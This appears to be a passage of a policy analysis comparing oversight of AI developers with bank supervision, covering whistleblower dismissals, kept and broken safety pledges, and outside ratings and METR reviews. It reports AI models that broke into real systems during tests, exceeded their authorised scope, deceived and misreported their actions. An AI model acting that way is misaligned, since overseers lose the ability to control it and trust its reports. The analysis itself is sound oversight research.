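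Retaliation seems to be common when employees expose serious misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The 82 percent figure rests on the employees' own accounts. The study shows why staff might stay silent, but it has no comparable figure for people whose allegations were false, so it doesn't show how much a dismissal should raise suspicion of fraud.

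It is hard to show that a dismissal was retaliation. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that he had sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI cited the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

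Together with the three in 2026, that makes five people with safety backgrounds in two leak inquiries. This looks like a pattern, but safety researchers often need to talk to outside experts, so even a fair inquiry might implicate more of them than of other staff. The evidence of retaliation would be much stronger if colleagues with similar contacts were treated more leniently, for example if product staff who shared as much with business partners were warned while safety staff lost their jobs.

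A supervisor could make that comparison from personnel files. It could also check whether the rule was in writing when the employee allegedly broke it, and whether managers discussed dismissing the employee before they knew of any breach. The answers would show whether OpenAI enforced a consistent policy in October 2026 or decided on the dismissal first and found a reason afterwards.

Even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing the three researchers, some of its staff will avoid outside evaluators altogether if they cannot tell what the researchers did wrong. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies supervise themselves is dangerous. He helps AI whistleblowers to speak out, so he is not a neutral observer, but his argument holds to some extent even on OpenAI's version of events, because the company investigated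 the alleged breach and decided the penalty itself. No outside body had to approve how it explained either to the remaining staff.

### False, mistaken and self-interested reports

Investigators often cannot confirm what employees report. NAVEX's clients substantiated a little under half of the reports they closed in the early 2020s. The rest were not all false, since an investigator may lack evidence or be protecting a manager. Deliberate lies are probably less of a problem than honest mistakes by people who saw only part of what happened.

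A whistleblower's self-interest is a reason to check the report more carefully, not to discard it. An employee who expects a bad performance review may file a complaint to make dismissal harder. Someone with shares in a competitor may gain from a scandal, and a reward for reporting can attract weak claims along with good ones. But a resentful employee may be the only person willing to describe a real problem. Dates can help, because a concern raised in writing months before a dispute with a manager is harder to explain as a tactic.

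Specific claims are the easiest to check. The accusation that "the company is reckless" could be made against almost any firm, but if a whistleblower says that a named model skipped a named review, an investigator can look at the approval record and talk to the people who should have signed it. Sutskever's memo contained specific claims of this kind, though he had not checked some of them with the people involved.

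The number of witnesses matters only if they know things independently. Suppose that an allegation has a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a credible witness is four times as likely to come forward if it is true as if it is false. With two independent witnesses the odds become:

(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 4 ≈ 1.8, or a probability of 64 percent

If the second witness is only repeating what the first one said, the calculation should include only one factor of four:

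(1 ÷ 9) × 4 ≈ 0.44, or a probability of 31 percent

Sutskever's memo relied largely on Murati's screenshots, so on those points the directors had something closer to one witness than two.

The reported warning about OpenAI's monitoring does well on most of these tests. It was specific, and the company's own employees gave it before the attack. But the public learned of it only after the attack had made it look prescient. Employees at a large AI developer probably give executives many warnings in a year, and journalists have little reason to write about those that came to nothing. A supervisor could ask for every written safety warning from the previous 12 months, including those that executives rejected, and check how many proved right and what executives did about each.

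## Broken, amended and kept safety commitments

Outsiders can check a published promise more easily than an employee's warning to executives, because they can compare the promise with what the company did, whereas they usually have to guess whether the warning was sound. Since 2023, AI developers have made many such promises about testing, computing power, documentation and when they would stop. Few of the well-known disputes over these promises involve a plain breach. Most are about what the promise meant or when it was due, and some are about whether the company was entitled to change it.

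A supervisor could sort promises by outcome, using the original wording and the company's later conduct:

| Outcome | Test | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | The time for acting has passed and the company did not act | OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge, if it was a promise to one team |
| Met late | The company acted after the date it had set | xAI's final safety framework |
| Rewritten before it fell due | The company changed or withdrew the promise before it had to act on it | Anthropic's promise to pause training |
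| Too vague to test | Informed people can read the wording in ways that give opposite verdicts | OpenAI's computing pledge, if it covered safety work in general |
| Kept at a cost | The company gave up time or money to meet a standard it had already published | OpenAI's limits on its Astra model in August 2026 |

The supervisor would need to save a copy of each promise on the day the company makes it, because companies revise their policies often.

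### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced that the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of the six said the problem got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, while the other said it had existed from the start.

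One source also told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant an even share each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that the pledge covered 20. After ten months the team should have received:

even schedule: 20 × (10 ÷ 48) ≈ 4.2 units

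1 unit a year at first: 1 × (10 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.8 units

A team that had received one unit would be far behind on the first schedule and slightly ahead on the second.

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. That July, several senators asked the company in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, what it was doing to meet the pledge and, if it was not meeting it, what percentage it was devoting. NDTV reported that OpenAI replied that it would uphold the pledge. Altman then described it as a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company."

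The 2023 announcement partly supports him. It called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, it also described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate from the new effort. Altman's version covers both, and it leaves out the words "secured to date." That omission matters a good deal for a company growing this fast. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, then after three years the 20 units would be only:

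20 ÷ (100 × 3³) ≈ 0.7 percent of the total

The broad version could also let OpenAI count spending that has little to do with the original purpose. In August 2026, the company estimated that monitoring its most capable models added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running them. This monitoring is valuable, but it is not the research OpenAI promised in 2023.

Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the team most likely collapsed because OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. Altman and Brockman, however, said at the time that they wanted to put more effort into testing models under development. A company can have good reasons to change its research strategy, but it should then say that the pledge has changed too.

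If OpenAI pledged the compute to its Superalignment team, it broke the pledge. If it pledged the compute to alignment research generally, the four years run until July 2027, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it has used for that so far. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing that figure and explaining how it calculated it.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

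In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports, with safety evaluations, for "all new significant model public releases." Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, 22 days later, on 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail.

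Google said the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. It said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That happened on 17 June, so by that standard the card was two months early. But the public could use the model from March, and people face the same risks whatever the company calls the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them.

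I would not go further than "met late" for this case, and even that depends on what counts as a release.

xAI's case is simpler because the company set its own date. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time, but the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, which made it due by 10 May. xAI let that date pass without public comment and published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

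xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, on 9 July, while its safety policy was still overdue. A late policy does little harm if the company releases nothing major in the meantime, so an examiner would ask about this release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels," which required stricter protections for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

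Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against theft by some insiders with access to the company's systems, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out. Anthropic weakened this commitment eight days before it fell due with the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied its third safety level.

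Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with rules for external review, recommendations for the industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

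The blogger TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. It seems more accurate to say that Anthropic rewrote its commitments, since there is no public evidence that a model's capabilities had already exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic also announced the change and gave its reasons, which is much better than quietly ignoring the old text.

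A promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when the company has a strong reason not to pause. Competition was always going to be the main such reason, and Anthropic cited it when it withdrew its promise. For anyone who had relied on the promise, the withdrawal therefore has nearly the same effect as a breach. External review may partly make up for the loss, because reviewers can contradict the company.

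Anthropic still paused some training later in 2026, after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. So a company may pause training without having promised to, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to.

The policy has also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic issued four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the numbering implies five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4, in less than five months. Some revisions are probably minor corrections, but a supervisor would have to establish which version was in force on the day of each decision.

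### OpenAI's restraint over Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical hacking abilities, and that it was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for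 longer, until 28 August. OpenAI then confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's delay is the best available example of a company keeping a safety promise to its own disadvantage, because it had already published the requirement for safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety. The timing was commercially awkward because Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

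Two things weaken the example. First, OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face incident, which would have justified much of the security work even without a framework. Second, the standard requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI has published no figure for how much is sufficient. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI slowed down, but not that it met the standard before it resumed.

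Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the following month looks like an even clearer sacrifice, but it is less closely tied to a published promise. On 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the model's planned October launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the quoted phrase to OpenAI and reports that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

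That bar is hard to find in anything OpenAI had published. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for honesty. *Path to Astra* did say that safeguards for a Critical model must cover unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also mentioned "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use," meaning tests that can stop a model from going further. Neither document says what result would have stopped GPT-6.1. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

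OpenAI's decision to hold back the model seems to have rested mainly on an internal standard. It is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch, and an examiner would give the company credit for that. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI keeps its public promises, because the public could not have known beforehand that these results would block a release. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since business customers would not want one that exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions. It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost by holding it back, though a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

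The public learned of this case from a newspaper. A company that cancels a model before outsiders hear of it may get no credit, so counts of kept promises are probably too low, as are counts of breaches.

OpenAI is now revising the standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The new version may well be stricter. One test would be whether it would have required at least as long a delay for Astra as the model stood in August 2026.

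### Scoring companies against shared commitments

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong. A fairer comparison scores many companies on every promise in a shared list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did this for the eight commitments from 2023, which 16 companies had signed by 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

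OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

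The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how will score zero, even though it may have good security reasons for not doing so. The researchers acknowledge that what companies have actually done remains highly uncertain. The commitments were often vaguely worded, so the researchers had to decide what would count as meeting them. Their main criticism is that the White House obtained public promises but created no mechanism to monitor them or tell the public about progress.

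OpenAI's first place also shows how much a company's ranking depends on which promises a study includes. The Superalignment pledge was not among the White House commitments, so it could not lower OpenAI's score.

The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 that had appeared against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development.

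The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that the companies had never agreed to meet. The study also assesses documents, so a company could score well with a detailed framework that it ignores. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. The study gave no score to those without a framework, although publishing one was the simplest thing they had promised.

Both studies are useful for finding missing promises and missing evidence. Nobody has tested whether a low-scoring company is more likely to have a serious accident, and such a test would be hard with so few companies.

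### How a missed promise differs from an uncorrected finding

A broken safety commitment resembles a bank's failure to correct a supervisory finding. In both cases, the managers knew what they were supposed to do and had time to do it, but did not. Signature Bank went years without an adequate emergency funding plan, which gave examiners evidence about its managers as well as its liquidity.

The main difference between a bank examiner's finding and an AI developer's safety commitment is who writes it. Examiners write a finding after seeing a weakness, and the bank cannot reword it or declare it closed. An AI developer generally writes its own commitment, sets the deadline, judges whether it has complied and can amend the text. An uncorrected finding is therefore evidence that a weakness exists and that managers have not fixed it. A missed commitment is mostly evidence that managers have not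 followed through. The developer may have promised something unnecessary, or something harder than it realised.

Banks often complain that supervisors' findings are unreasonable or trivial. An AI developer has weaker grounds for that complaint when it falls short of a standard it designed, announced and took credit for.

A bank's own risk limits are the closer parallel to an AI developer's safety commitments. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both breached limits they had set for themselves. Silicon Valley Bank responded by changing an assumption behind the measure, and Signature raised the limit. In hindsight, those changes were better warnings than many of the formal findings, which suggests that a supervisor should closely examine amendments to an AI developer's framework, especially those made shortly before a launch.

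### Whether punishment would lead companies to promise less

If a supervisor punishes broken promises, companies may find it safest to make none. Press coverage already creates a somewhat similar incentive. Anthropic drew headlines in 2026 for withdrawing a promise to pause, while companies that had never made such a promise drew no headlines for lacking one.

The incentive can be written down simply. Let b be what a company gains in trust from making a promise, p the chance that it will fail to keep it, and c the penalty for failing. The company will promise if:

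b > p × c

If b = 2, p = 0.25 and c = 4, the expected penalty is 1, so the company makes the promise. If the supervisor raises the penalty to 12, the expected penalty is 3 and the company stays silent.

The supervisor could also penalize companies that promise nothing. If the penalty were 2, a company would again choose to promise, because its net loss would be 1 instead of 2. The supervisor would have to set minimum content for the promises, since otherwise companies would choose ones so easy to keep that p is close to zero. The supervisor would then be writing part of the requirement, and the promise would be more like a finding.

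A supervisor could also base penalties on how a company changes or drops a commitment. A company that announces a change months ahead, explains it and offers a comparable replacement could face little more than questions. Dropping a commitment silently, or a week before it applies, could bring much heavier penalties. Companies would still be free to correct mistakes, which they need because nobody in 2023 could have written a good safety policy for the models of 2026.

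Even a promise that a company can break without consequences gives employees and journalists something to quote, as Superalignment's staff could when OpenAI refused them chips. I am therefore only partly convinced by another reply, that such promises are not worth protecting. On this view, the public learns little from them and would learn more from a shorter list that companies intend to keep.

Companies can also weaken their promises when they face no threat of punishment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI added a clause to its framework that year allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of regulation, not penalties, when it dropped its pause commitment. Competitors' behaviour may therefore discourage ambitious promises more than the fear of being caught breaking them does.

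The objection is strongest where laws hold companies to their published frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go further. Keeping the two apart is reasonable, since a company should be able to try out stricter rules without creating a legal duty. But it also lets the company put promises it would rather not have enforced in the voluntary document. A supervisor could watch whether commitments move from the voluntary document into the legal one as they mature, or only in the other direction.

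## Outside ratings of how AI developers are run

No one grades AI developers the way examiners grade banks. The closest equivalents are expert panels and outside evaluators. Expert panels grade and compare many companies, but they rely mostly on published documents and see little confidential information. Evaluators such as METR check particular claims and see more confidential information, but only at companies that invite them and on terms those companies largely set.

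### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ratings are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies in six areas for the latest edition, published in July 2026. Their evidence covered 37 indicators and came from public material, such as model cards and research papers, and from a survey of the companies.

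The experts gave a letter grade for each area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3 and so on) and averaged them. The table compares the institute's July grades with those in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance, December 2025 | Governance, July 2026 |
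|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C- | C- |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F |

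The governance grade is the one here most like a bank's management rating, but it is based on only four of the 37 indicators. If the six areas count equally, it makes up about 17 percent of the overall score. In practice, bank examiners have given management about half the weight in a bank's overall rating.

Some of the changes between editions are too small to mean much. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped by 0.03, just below the C+ boundary of 2.3. With seven graders and six equally weighted areas, one grader marking one area a full letter lower would reduce the overall score by:

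1 ÷ (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024

One slightly stricter expert, or a change in the panel's membership, could explain OpenAI's lower grade. The falls at xAI (0.52) and DeepSeek (0.55) are about 20 times as large and harder to explain this way.

The reviewers' comments are more useful to a supervisor than the letter grades. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that advises on safety. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An examiner could probably find out in an afternoon by asking for the approval rules. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

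The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was breaking down before governments had a lasting replacement.

The overall grade combines how a company is run with many other factors, such as watermarks, current harms and military contracts. The reviewers said that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

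The grades are also getting old. Bank ratings went out of date within months, and AI companies change faster than banks. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and before the October dismissals, and it still listed the July edition on its home page in early December.

### SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has a narrower focus and rates how well companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Stelling and colleagues did their scoring of safety frameworks at SaferAI. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none of them better than weak.

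SaferAI's ratings concentrate on risk management, so they are closer in subject to the management rating than the overall *AI Safety Index* grade is. But a bank examiner also checks whether staff follow the procedures, while SaferAI has to rely mainly on what companies publish. A score of 35 percent sounds much worse than a C+, but nobody has calibrated either scale against actual harm, so the companies' rankings are probably more informative than the scores and grades themselves.

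### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic assessed the dangers from its models and argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

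Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This is a bit like a bank having a satisfactory composite rating but a poor management rating. A small lender with weak controls may be in no danger because it cannot yet make large bets, but it loses that protection as it grows. Anthropic's models are quickly becoming more capable, so METR's reason for agreeing with the company may stop applying.

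The internal report also included examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that graded monitoring from the public report would therefore probably have been too generous.

This was a fairly light review, based on one document. Anthropic also had the right to veto it or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. A veto is a problem even when a company does not use it, because readers cannot know whether other reviews went unpublished.

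METR's access to Anthropic has varied from one review to the next, whereas a bank cannot narrow an examiner's access between visits. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal materials, written answers and interviews with employees. In a review the following March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

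Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had since begun giving a METR team broader, "employee-like access" to its information. The October review came out five days later, but METR had started it under the old terms.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more confidential data. It covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

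The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than a factor of 2. Privately, its central estimate was just under 2. The company suspected this was an overestimate but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it obscured how close the estimate was to 2.

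Readers still cannot check most of this. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for both safety and commercial reasons. METR was still able to disclose that the redactions existed and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

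Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also reveal problems before the reviewer reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

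### Anthropic and the twelve management factors

The 1996 list of management factors shows roughly how much of an examiner's work outsiders could do. The next table applies the list to Anthropic, the developer for which outside evaluators have published the most detailed reviews of this kind.

| Management factor | Could an outsider grade it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and executives | Needs access | Board papers, and what directors learned about the Claude incidents |
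| Planning for and responding to new risks | Roughly | Safety policies; the training pause and staff moves of 2026 |
| Policies and controls, and whether staff follow them | Needs access | Anthropic publishes many policies but few compliance records |
| Management information and risk monitoring | Needs access | Alerts, missed cases and reports to executives |
| Audit and internal controls | Needs access | Internal audits and tests of the security around model weights |
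| Compliance with laws and internal policies | Needs access | Breach logs, legal advice and approvals for each model |
| Responsiveness to auditors and supervisors | Roughly | Evaluators' published criticisms, compared with later reports |
| Management depth and succession | Needs access | Succession plans and interviews with deputies |
| Influence of a dominant individual | Needs access | Private interviews with directors and staff |
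| Pay and self-dealing | Mostly | Stock-market filings |
| Serving the community's banking needs | No counterpart | A public-benefit purpose is the nearest thing, but too general to grade |
| Overall performance and risk profile | No counterpart for risk | Accounts show financial results, not the danger from models |

Outsiders can assess three of the twelve factors, seven require inside access, and two have no proper counterpart at AI developers. Another reader might classify one or two factors differently, but the ones that matter most for early warning would probably still require inside access.

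Pay and self-dealing at Anthropic have become easier to judge because the company is preparing to list its shares. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it has filed its S-1, the registration document for a US share sale. Securities rules require the filing to cover top executives' pay and significant dealings between insiders and the company. Anthropic need not disclose in it whether a manager lost a bonus for missing a safety target, which Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could check at the bank.

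Responsiveness is one of the few factors on which outsiders can grade Anthropic, because METR publishes its criticisms. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. That would support a 2, though a stricter grader might give a 3 because METR found serious gaps in another part of the August report.

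Risk monitoring is one area where an examiner's access could reveal more than outside raters can see. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a safety classifier (a program that screens for dangerous requests). The public knows about this gap only because Anthropic found it and chose to report it. An examiner could ask how the company tests its classifiers and who should have noticed the gap.

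Some public evidence on the accuracy of information is less flattering. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a configuration error, not misaligned goals, best explained the Claude incidents, and later retreated from that position. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. An examiner could compare the letter with what Anthropic's own researchers were telling executives at the time.

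### Whether the graders agree, and whom they depend on

The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. This may make them franker, but it also prevents anyone from measuring how far they agree. An average of 2.0 could come from seven experts who all gave a C, or from a split panel:

(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 7 = 2.0

A supervisor should treat the two cases very differently. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each area without naming anyone.

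SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two companies. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because the ratings are not independent. Both sets of graders relied heavily on the same company documents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to having one examiner look at several firms. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Repeating it with two separate teams would show how much the conclusions depend on who does the work, much as rotating federal and state examiners did for banks.

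Conflicts of interest could raise or lower the grades. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

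Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard addresses financial ties better than friendships. METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which is decent evidence that it will say unwelcome things. Those criticisms don't resolve Gyges's point about authority, because an evaluator that needs permission to return still has a reason to be careful. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR may also make employees warier of talking to evaluators.

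The Future of Life Institute may have the opposite bias, because low grades help the cause of AI regulation. It runs public campaigns about AI, and one of its graders, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for regulation. The grades may still be fair, but individual marks are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics.

Publishing the evidence would ease several of these problems, as Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce evidence and share as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. The November redactions show that publication depends heavily on the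 company's consent.

### The reward for good paperwork

The institute lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Several involve publishing documents. For example, it recommends that DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework, and that DeepSeek publicise a whistleblower policy. These requests are sensible, because it is hard to hold a company to commitments it hasn't written down. But a company could meet them by drafting good documents and changing little else, much as Silicon Valley Bank did with its risk programme.

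The graders are aware of this, as their comments on Meta show. They also concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' conduct. But they have no way to verify a document that seems convincing.

Candour is also hard to rate. The blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing facts, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. This would raise or lower the company's rating depending on whether the grader counts disclosures or incidents. If a single score falls whenever a company admits something, other companies will learn to admit less. An examiner could instead use separate factors, giving the company a better grade for honest information and a worse one for controls.

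### No failures to test the grades against

Economists could test bank ratings because hundreds of banks had failed. No AI developer has yet caused the sort of catastrophe that these grades are partly meant to warn about, so there is nothing to calculate a likelihood ratio from. Even a few disasters would settle little. Suppose that graders rank nine companies and a disaster then strikes one of the bottom three. Luck alone would produce that result a third of the time. If three separate disasters all struck companies in the bottom three, the chance of luck would be:

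(1/3)³ ≈ 0.04

Only then would the grades pass a conventional statistical test, and nobody should want to wait for that.

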